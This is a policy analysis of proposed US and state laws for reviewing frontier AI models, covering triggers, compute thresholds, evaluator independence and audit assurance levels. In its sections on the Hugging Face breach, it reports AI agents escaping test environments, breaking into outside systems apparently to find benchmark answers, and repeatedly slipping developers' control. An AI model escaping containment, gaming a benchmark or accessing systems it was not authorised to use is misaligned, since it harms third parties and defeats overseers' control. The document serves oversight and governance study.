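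The SAFE AI Act would require testing earlier. Under the discussion draft, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Schuett and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement in 2024. Evaluators who had worked beside Heron's engineers since January would need less time to test Heron in March than an outside team would. But they might also become too friendly with the people they were supposed to check.

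The draft goes further than any other in regulating the pace of development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal center that now tests models developers submit voluntarily, require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources used to build new models. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

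The limit on computing power for AI systems that do research would be easier to enforce than the limit on capabilities, because CAISI could measure that computing power at any time. Developers often do not know how capable a model will be until they have trained it. If the limit allowed Heron's successor to be twice as good at breaking into networks and it turned out to be four times as good, the company could have acted in good faith and still not known it had exceeded the limit until it tested the model. Because it might then have to shelve the model, it would have a reason to test less thoroughly. The draft's placement of government evaluators inside the company would reduce that temptation and so help enforce the capability limit.

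SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If Heron strayed from a customer's task and damaged a hospital's records, the hospital could seek compensation from the developer. This liability might not cover the October break-in, when Heron followed a criminal's instructions. Liability would also be inadequate for a disaster too large for the developer to pay for, but the draft also relies on other measures.

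Hashim and colleagues call the draft the strongest of the three leading proposals, and the only bipartisan one now that Obernolte is not on the revised FRONTIER. They mainly criticize its timing. Emergency halt orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Heron went from the start of training to public release in about six months, so a developer could build and sell three such models, one after another, before the evaluators started work.

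FRONTIER would probably be no faster, at least in its July form. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable license to hire a reviewer. If the department and developers used all the time allowed, this would also take about 18 months, even if the department licensed an organization on the day it finished the rules. The bill's emergency powers, like those in SAFE AI, would not be subject to this delay.

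Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed something between these bills. Her October framework, which is not a bill, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write safety standards and independent auditors verify that developers meet them before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Her framework may matter more than most because she could chair the committee from January. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would leave no decisions about the most powerful systems to review. Their proposal would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

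Industry objections to the stronger proposals start with cost and uniformity. CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, wants a single national standard. Its president, Matt Schruers, warned in March that "an overly restrictive approach not calibrated for risk" could invite legal challenge. His warning was general and predates both MONITOR and SAFE AI, but it applies most directly to a system that requires permission for every advanced model.

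### Cabined discretion

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would make evaluation compulsory and narrow what the government may do with it. The framework covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that escape human control, and automated research that could amplify the other three. Developers would have to test for all four, publish a risk report at least every six months, and regularly engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, have access to the most capable models, and publish its own view of whether the developer had judged the risk correctly.

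METR's November review of Anthropic's risk report was voluntary. The framework would have made such a review compulsory within six months of the law's enactment.

The framework then sets out options for blocking unsafe models. In the first, an agency would look for four violations:

- the developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified enough
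- the evaluator did not have enough time or access
- the developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place

If the agency found a violation, it could seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer had corrected the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. To prevent overreach, Anthropic suggests several limits that lawmakers could combine. One is to make the agency go to court for any remedy. Another is what it calls "cabined discretion", under which the agency may act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of risk.

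Suppose the agency's staff believe Heron is too dangerous, but the evaluator thinks the risk is low. Under cabined discretion, the staff can only ask whether the evaluator had a financial interest in the company, understood cyberattacks, and had enough time with Heron. If the answers are satisfactory, Heron stays on the market despite their concerns. If the evaluator instead finds a significant risk, the agency can act even if its staff disagree.

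The case for this is that officials couldn't punish a company they dislike just by announcing that its models are dangerous. They would need a missing document, a flawed evaluation or somebody else's adverse finding. The Cato Institute's worry about political retaliation therefore applies less to such an agency than to a licensing office. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this argument, since it had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June on Washington's orders, but that interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

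The drawback is that the agency would then depend heavily on the evaluator. If an evaluator disputed a step in a developer's reasoning but not its conclusion, as METR did with Anthropic in November, the agency could not act under the fourth violation. The agency would also be powerless if a competent and honest evaluator was mistaken. Agency staff who disagreed with an evaluator's judgment would also have a reason to find fault with its access instead.

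Anthropic hopes that a government agency will eventually be able to carry out these evaluations itself, and perhaps replace the private evaluators. If the same agency also handled enforcement, cabined discretion would lose most of its meaning, because the agency's own view of the risk would count as the finding that allowed it to act. To keep the limit, a statute would have to assign evaluation and enforcement to separate bodies.

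The draft AEGIS Act is narrower than the framework. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The draft leaves out automated research, the fourth risk in the framework. It also would not let the government block a model just because an evaluation was missing, which could have been enough to stop further releases under the framework.

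Under the proposal described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The law firm notes that no incident disclosed by the leading labs has caused damage on this scale. The lack of such incidents is weak evidence of how often the power would be useful, since it is meant to be used before the damage happens.

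Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER, and the clearest reason is the procedure for halting a model. FRONTIER lets the Secretary stop a model first and defend the decision later, while AEGIS requires the department to persuade a judge while the model is still running. If Heron were helping attackers damage thousands of networks within hours, even a fast hearing could come too late. But if the Secretary were acting out of spite, the developer would much rather have the judge decide first. Anthropic's June framework proposed reducing this conflict with a provisional remedy that would expire unless a court upheld it.

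### Shutdown without a prior review

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days from enactment to write rules requiring covered companies to be able to halt their systems. It would not require anyone to review a model before use. Companies would have to report certain incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

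The duty to keep a working off switch does well on the earlier tests. It burdens the developer much less than a delayed release would, an outsider can check it by asking for a demonstration, and it makes other decisions easier to reverse. It also leaves all other decisions to the developer. Lieu calls it "a common sense idea" and wants Congress to pass it before January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership. He is also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, which suggests that he does not think shutdown powers are enough.

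They are not, because the department would first have to learn that something was wrong, and a company could take 15 days to tell it. A switch also would not stop somebody else from running copies of the weights on their own computers.

### Five questions for each proposal

The table shows what each proposal would require to be reviewed, when the review would happen, who would conduct it, whose standard would apply, and who could stop the model. The FRONTIER row describes the July text.

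| Proposal | Subject of review | Timing | Reviewer | Standard | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | The largest developers' frameworks, governance and safeguards | At least every six months; release need not wait | Licensed private organizations | The bill's balance of benefits and risks, as the reviewer applies it | The Secretary of Commerce |
| MONITOR | Advanced models | Before release | Private verification organizations | The new federal regulator's evaluation regime | The government, by refusing approval |
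| SAFE AI (draft) | Models, and the pace of development | Before internal use and before release | Government evaluators inside the company | Government safety standards | The Secretary of Commerce |
| AEGIS (draft) | Developers and their frontier models | Periodically | Private evaluators registered with the government | The evaluator's view of the listed risks | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
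| AI Kill Switch | Reported incidents | After an incident | The Department of Homeland Security | Its rules on shutdown ability | The Department of Homeland Security |

The breach of Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 prompted much of this activity, so it is a useful test case for all five proposals. It began when an internal evaluation prompted an unreleased model to attempt advanced hacking. OpenAI disclosed the breach two days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Erin Houchin, a cosponsor, cited a system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that week.

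The Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied. Broadband Breakfast points out that it covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. MONITOR's approval rule would not have applied either, because OpenAI was not asking to release the model. Under AEGIS, the Commerce Department would have had to convince a judge that the model posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, which would be hard to prove from one break-in.

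SAFE AI would have required tests before internal deployment, but this accident happened during a test. Government evaluators might have noticed that the test environment was insecure, or they might have been running the test themselves. FRONTIER's reviewers could have examined the company's containment before the breach, since their work covers internal use and governance. However, they could only have recommended a fix, and OpenAI could have kept testing while it considered the recommendation. This report's earlier tests favored compulsory review of containment during training. Periodic review of the whole company does that better than an approval rule that applies only once a model is ready for deployment.

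## Which models and events trigger a duty

A law on testing and containment would have had no effect on the Hugging Face breach if it did not cover the company, the model or the test. The conditions that bring a duty into force are its trigger. They can concern the developer, the model, the risk the model poses, and what the developer does with it. Usually several must hold at once. For example, Heron's developer must publish a transparency report under California law only if the company counts as a frontier developer, Heron counts as a frontier model, and the company is making Heron available to outsiders.

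### The thresholds

The table gives the main figures. The Great American AI Act is the June 2026 draft that Obernolte and Trahan later turned into FRONTIER.

| Law or proposal | Developer | Model | Harm or event |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Any size for basic duties; revenue above $500 million for the main ones | More than 10^26 operations in training | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident |
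| EU AI Act | Any company that puts the model on the EU market | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Systemic risk, with no casualty or dollar figure |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Revenue above $50 million for basic duties | More than 10^26 operations | Similar to the states, but not limited to a single incident |
| Anthropic's framework | AI revenue above $500 million, or AI research spending above $1 billion a year | More than 10^25 operations | California's definition, with four listed risks |
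| AI Kill Switch Act | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year | More than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices | Incidents outside structured testing |

The three $500 million thresholds count different revenue. The states count all revenue of a company and its affiliates in the previous calendar year, so an AI laboratory owned by a supermarket chain could qualify as large before it sold anything. Anthropic's framework counts only revenue from AI. The Kill Switch Act counts only what the system itself earned in the previous year, which may exempt a new system just when people know least about it. If Heron goes on public sale in July and earns $5 million a day, it will earn about $920 million by the end of December. But if the bill means calendar years, its developer would have no duty under the bill until January, because Heron earned nothing the year before.

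A revenue test also misses a laboratory funded by investors rather than sales. Suppose a laboratory spends $1.5 billion a year on research, trains a model above 10^26 operations and has no customers yet. California would require basic transparency and incident reports from it, but no safety framework. Anthropic's alternative test, based on research spending, would cover it.

The harm figures in the state laws also have a weakness, because the damage must come from a single incident. Suppose that copies of a model, running unsupervised for 40 different customers, each get into a hospital's network and do $30 million of damage. The $1.2 billion total would be a catastrophe under those laws if it counted as one incident but not if it counted as 40, even though the same missing safeguard caused all the damage. The Great American draft dropped the single-incident condition, according to Future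 of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### Counting operations

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Under SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. If the original run took 7 × 10^25 operations and reinforcement learning took another 2 × 10^25, the model is just below the 10^26 threshold. An update that takes 2 × 10^25 more brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and makes it a frontier model.

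A developer therefore can't avoid the duty by splitting one model's training into stages. It may be able to do so through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers, because the counting rule does not explicitly include the operations used to train the larger model.

This rule became much more important in December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion. Anthropic's count therefore seems to cover the same stages as California's. The main doubt is about models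 that Anthropic built on older ones, because California would add the older model's training to the total and Anthropic's figure may not.

Unless that changes the totals a great deal, some of the most capable models on sale in 2026 fall outside the law's definition of a "frontier model." Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, because training, or even starting to train, one model above the threshold is enough. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, thinks the disclosure is consistent with the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the threshold.

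But most of SB 53's duties apply model by model. The company's safety framework has to cover only its models above the line. For models below the line, the company doesn't have to publish transparency reports, and the law encourages but doesn't require it to report incidents. Anthropic has still published system cards (reports on a model's tests and risks) for smaller models such as Haiku 5.5, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. So the public has lost little so far, but it relies on the company to keep publishing those reports voluntarily.

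Lowering the threshold would help for a while. Nesov guesses that training methods introduced in 2026 get about three times as much out of each operation. If methods improved that much every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore keep such models covered for slightly more than two years.

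The EU handles this better because its threshold of 10^25 training operations creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but it can't change the threshold itself.

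Compute still has advantages. Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how many operations it will use and therefore which duties will apply. Outsiders can check the figure against the company's chips and running time without judging how capable the model is. SB 53 instructs the department to prefer definitions with these qualities, so the department may be reluctant to abandon compute altogether.

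### Other ways to find the frontier

The Kill Switch Act measures the cost of computing instead. Suppose a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 1.5 × 10^18 useful operations in that time. The bill's $100 million threshold buys 50 million chip-hours, or 7.5 × 10^25 operations, which is close to the state threshold. If the price of computing halves, the same money buys 1.5 × 10^26 operations. A fixed cost threshold exempts larger and larger training runs as chips improve, which adds to the problem of more efficient training methods. Raising the threshold with general inflation would exempt even larger runs.

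OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins (lower is better). Kaplan replied that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its loss. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of an index of general ability, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. A limit set at 0.89 would therefore have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to the more capable o3. It would also have encouraged developers to use more reinforcement learning, which can itself teach a model to raise its scores in unintended ways.

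A capability trigger is based directly on what makes a model dangerous, but the developer learns the test results only after at least some of the training, which is too late for a duty to secure the run from the start. Testing is also getting less reliable. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A general capability index could also miss a model that has a mediocre overall score but is very good at designing pathogens. A developer that expects a bad result has a reason to test less, as Ball and Ramakrishnan warned.

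Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's ability after all training is complete, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. In its June framework, Anthropic also anticipates a capability threshold, because the number of computing operations needed to train a dangerous model may fall.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's entity-based trigger identifies which companies to regulate, but each company makes thousands of decisions, so the law must also specify which events require external review. As training gets cheaper, the small developers that this trigger misses also become more important. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

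A different approach is to measure what a company does with its computers. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the computing power that companies use to improve their models' capabilities. They expect companies to relabel this work, so their definition is deliberately too broad. Training a model to find software flaws, for instance, could be defensive research, product development or preparation for a more powerful model. Counting all computing would be simplest, but a company that reached its limit could then not use its remaining computers for safety research.

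A statute would probably work best if it covered any company that passed either a compute threshold or a spending threshold, and used test results to determine the company's further duties. Anthropic's framework covers only companies that exceed 10^25 operations and also meet one of its financial tests, so a company that spent $5 billion a year on very efficient models could fall outside it.

### Before release

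Many duties begin when a developer releases a model. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. When Heron's developer gives the model to security firms in June, that counts as deployment if the firms will use Heron to protect their clients, but not if they will mainly test it. Use by the developer's own engineers never counts.

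Release is no longer a reasonable proxy for when a powerful model begins to matter. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan's charts show three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. A rule triggered by release would not have covered the November model, which scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model the company had released.

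The state laws partly close this gap by requiring summaries of the risks from internal use. A large developer's framework must also describe how it reviews risks before it uses a frontier model "extensively internally". The law does not define "extensively", so it is unclear whether the term covers twenty engineers using a model for a month or two thousand using it for an afternoon. A threshold based on the computing power used to run the model would be easier to check if the company had to keep records.

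*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked Congress for a more precise rule that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic says it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, with an exemption for alignment and security work. The newsletter objects that the company decides which work is exempt. A statute that copied the exemption would need someone other than the developer to check it, for the same reason that Westover and Sheffield worry about relabeling.

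### The Hugging Face breach

A rule that took effect on the first day of internal deployment could still come too late. In July 2026, while OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws, an agent escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Investigators at Hugging Face believe it was looking for the benchmark's answers, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They recovered records of about 17,600 actions it took from July 9 to July 13. The only customer content it reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with tests of this kind.

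OpenAI later said that the main model involved was an internal research model with reduced safeguards. Tests of dangerous abilities may need reduced safeguards, because a filter that blocks the model from writing an attack also keeps testers from seeing whether it could write one. This makes such testing one of the riskier things a developer does with a model.

California's law was in force at the time, but the state said the hack did not meet the threshold for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the definition of a critical safety incident, losing control of a model counts only if somebody is hurt. The damage was far below $1 billion, and breaking out of a test environment is not necessarily deception.

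The New York and Illinois laws probably would not have covered the breach any better, even if they had already taken effect, because their definitions are similar. Anthropic's framework would not clearly have required a report either, because it drops the injury condition for stolen weights but keeps it for loss of control. The Great American draft is the most likely to have covered the breach, since its definition of an incident does not require actual harm.

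Whether EU duties applied is harder to determine. They may not cover a model that has never been on the market, but CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that only one of the two models under test was unreleased, so the Commission might have had authority over part of the incident. Of the bills in Congress, only FRONTIER and SAFE AI might have helped, by giving reviewers a chance to notice the weak containment.

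In November, California sued OpenAI under the state's general laws on public nuisance and unfair competition. OpenAI denies that it deserves to be singled out, and no court has tested the allegations. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported only 27 such incidents. The figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. But if it is right, California, which had the first frontier AI law, learned of most of these incidents only by opening an investigation.

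The suit also describes an escape on September 20, during a training run. OpenAI allegedly noticed within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. A better trigger would be any case where a model gains access to a computer or service its developer did not authorize it to use. That would cover both escapes, whether or not anyone got hurt. It would also produce many trivial reports, so a developer could send minor reports in a monthly batch and serious ones immediately. A panel convened by California's governor has recommended wider incident reporting and a 48-hour deadline for critical incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

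### When an update counts as a new decision

The state laws leave each large developer to decide which updates are substantial enough to need a new transparency report. The Great American draft would have let the Secretary of Commerce write the criteria and would have required reviewers to revisit a favorable finding after a major change.

Counting the operations in an update is one way to make the line precise. An earlier California bill would have covered any model made by fine-tuning an already covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. That threshold would cover a long period of further training. It would not cover Heron's September update, which gave the model new permissions but needed hardly any training, or the removal of a filter, which needs none. The same bill defined a post-training modification much more broadly, including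 changes to a model's capabilities "by any means", which would cover new tools.

Anthropic's framework would instead require a new system card when a developer puts a model on general release and, for any of the four listed risks, the model is materially more capable than any the developer has deployed before or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. This is the best of the existing tests because weaker safeguards are enough to trigger it, even if the model is no more capable.

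It has two gaps. Heron's limited release to security firms in June might not count as general access. Small steps can also add up, as they do under the nuclear formula. Five updates that each make Heron 8% better at breaking into networks make it 47% better in total. Using the last externally reviewed version as the baseline would close the second gap. The law should also name permissions, because a model with a customer's passwords can do damage that it could not do in a chat window.

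### Three cases

Three imaginary models show how these triggers work together. All belong to a company with $2 billion in annual AI revenue.

Heron took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and is already on sale. In November its developer switches off the filter that blocks requests for malicious code, because security firms have complained about the filter. Osprey took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The company never sells it but uses it for nine months to write code for its successor. Wren is an efficient model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train. It is better than Heron at breaking into networks, and the company sells it to the public.

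| Law or proposal | Wren | Osprey | Heron without its filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Outside the model threshold | Framework and internal-risk summaries apply; no transparency report | New report only if the developer's own criteria treat the change as substantial |
| EU AI Act | Covered if on the EU market | Unclear while it stays in-house | Covered; the developer must reassess the risk |
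| Anthropic's framework | Covered | In the risk report if substantially riskier than released models | New system card if the change counts as a deployment |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Outside: about $80 million of computing at the earlier price | Outside: not offered to others | Covered once it has earned enough in a previous year |

Kaplan's disclosure makes Wren a realistic case. California could cover models like Wren by copying the EU's power to designate a model based on its capabilities, so that the state could act without waiting for the legislature to agree on a new numerical threshold. To cover Osprey, the law needs a duty that begins with internal use, and preferably also a containment duty that begins with testing.

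Heron's missing filter is the easiest to overlook because the model's weights are unchanged, as are its scores on any test run without the filter. If the developer's framework promised only "appropriate safeguards" and didn't name this filter, the developer could argue that nothing had changed.

The outcome would be different again if Heron's weights were public. A startup could download the model, remove its safeguards and sell the modified version. The startup probably would not count as a frontier developer under California law, because it would not have used 10^26 operations itself. Heron's original developer would have changed nothing, so it would have nothing new to report either. The original release is therefore the last event that a law can reliably use as a trigger for open-weight models.

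## Who carries out the review and what follows from a bad finding

Once a trigger makes a review mandatory, somebody has to choose the reviewer, pay for the work, provide access, set a standard, publish the result and act on it. A mandate can fail at any of these steps. Homewood and colleagues divide the design of a compliance review into six questions: who conducts it, what information the reviewer can use, how the reviewer assesses compliance, what outsiders learn, how the findings affect development and deployment, and when reviews happen. For each question they suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach. They also warn that reviews can create security risks, add costs and damage a company's reputation. Evidence from another industry suggests that who pays the reviewer also matters a great deal, though their list doesn't treat payment as a separate question.

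### Choosing and paying the reviewer

A legislator can assign the review to government evaluators, government-licensed private verifiers, or auditors that the developer hires, as Illinois will. The table compares their usual strengths and weaknesses.

| | Government evaluators | Licensed private verifiers | Auditors the developer hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | No fee from the developer, but exposed to political pressure | Depends on who selects and pays them; the government can revoke a license | Weakest, because the developer can replace an auditor it dislikes |
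| Skill | May know classified facts about weapons; cannot match the developers' salaries | Can specialize and pay market salaries | Drawn from the same small pool |
| Speed | Slow if short of staff | Quick once licensed, though licensing takes time | Quickest to start |
| Capture | Staff may grow friendly with the developer or hope to work there | May compete for clients by being lenient | Repeat business rewards leniency |

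Developers currently choose their own reviewers. Anthropic selected METR, SecureBio (a biosecurity nonprofit) and Faculty (an AI business owned by Accenture). The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 provides for independent reviews but doesn't clearly explain how to conduct them, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access to models, and protection for reviewers from company retaliation.

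METR removes part of the conflict of interest by relying on donations. It accepts no payment for its reviews, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although developers give it free access to their models. It still depends on developers, because it would have few frontier models to study if they withdrew that access.

Anthropic has also tried using its own model, Claude, as a much cheaper reviewer. It gave Claude access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked whether a draft of the August 2026 risk report misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude took 24 minutes and began its review by declaring a conflict of interest. Such a review may catch careless omissions before publication,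 but it can't replace an outside reviewer because Anthropic trained Claude.

The best evidence on payment comes from a field experiment on industrial pollution. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many heavily polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year, and the plants normally choose and pay their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan followed 473 plants for two years. About half stayed in the usual system. For the rest, the experiment changed several things at once:

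- Each plant got an auditor at random, so it could not pick a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- A second team returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, which is mostly soot and dust, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a standard. The plants in that group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical variation among plants, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment does not show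 how much each one contributed.

Central payment would be the easiest measure to apply to AI. New York already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running its disclosure system, and a state could collect audit fees the same way. Back-checks would also work for anything a second team can repeat, such as running a sample of the auditor's tests on the same saved version of Heron. They would work less well for judgments, because two honest experts can read the same risk report and disagree.

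Assigning auditors at random is harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and many firms able to measure smoke. The United States has only five to ten frontier developers and few organizations that can assess them, and a reviewer may need months to learn how a company works. A lottery among three competent auditors would still be better than letting the developer choose, provided that none of them had recently worked for the developer.

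Invented figures can show how these measures interact. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from Heron's developer, and an unfavorable report would give it a 50% chance of losing next year's contract. An honest unfavorable report therefore costs it $500,000 on average. Suppose also that an official body rechecks one report in five, always detects a false one, and punishes it by revoking a license worth $4 million to the auditor. A false report then costs the auditor $800,000 on average, so honesty is the better choice. If the body rechecks only one report in ten, that cost falls to $400,000 and the auditor earns more by lying. Random assignment and central payment would remove most of the $500,000 loss from honest reporting, so fewer rechecks would be enough to deter false reports.

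Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American public companies. They also want cooling-off periods when people move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor.

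### Access and what it can establish

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of several versions of a model, with filters on and off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious failures of safeguards | Abilities that need skilled testing to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
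| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, training records, full safety cases, staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked results, gaps between policy and practice | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and their weights, all relevant staff and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
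| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

An auditor at the first level mostly accepts the company's statements as true. At the second level, the auditor gathers direct evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's tests and checking that the model examined is the one customers use, but still assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected the second level to be feasible by the middle of the year, and thought the third and fourth might be possible during 2027 if investment began soon.

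The assumption of good faith is a bigger problem for a mandate than for a voluntary review. Companies that invite reviewers usually have less to hide, but a mandate would also cover a developer that had concealed a training run, which a second-level audit could miss. Legislators could still require second-level audits now, because they catch negligence and careless testing, but they should not treat a favorable report as proof that nobody lied.

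A shortage of qualified people is a bigger obstacle than the cost to developers. A $1 million audit would cost Heron about five hours of revenue at $5 million a day. CAISI, the federal testing center, has a $15 million budget, which would pay for at most 15 second-level audits if the center did nothing else. The same budget would support 50 evaluators if each cost $300,000 a year, including computing and overhead. Anthropic is hosting six METR staff, and placing teams of that size at ten developers would take 60 people.

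Private reviewers can grow faster than CAISI. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to METR's *Updates*, nearly five times CAISI's annual budget. But METR also does work at several developers, and a government that relied on it entirely could not independently check its conclusions. CAISI could sensibly use its small budget to keep enough experts to repeat some private tests and recognize a poor audit.

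Access also makes the reviewer a target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, they probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either. Developers also worry about leaks to competitors. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight*, a Reuters report from October 2026, describes two precautions under discussion. Developers' employees could watch embedded evaluators at work, and an evaluator embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time. The first might discourage staff from speaking freely. The second would shrink an already small pool of experts and prevent one team from comparing two developers.

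### Who controls the standard and the report

Even a reviewer with excellent access can answer the wrong question. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria instead of just confirming results that the company selected. Heron's auditor could then choose the networks used to test the model and decide whether they were well defended. The law would still need to set the acceptable level of risk, because otherwise two auditors could run identical tests and reach opposite verdicts.

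Developers have sought control over how reviewers report their findings. According to the same Reuters report, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as late as October 5, although both had publicly promised editorial independence the month before. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

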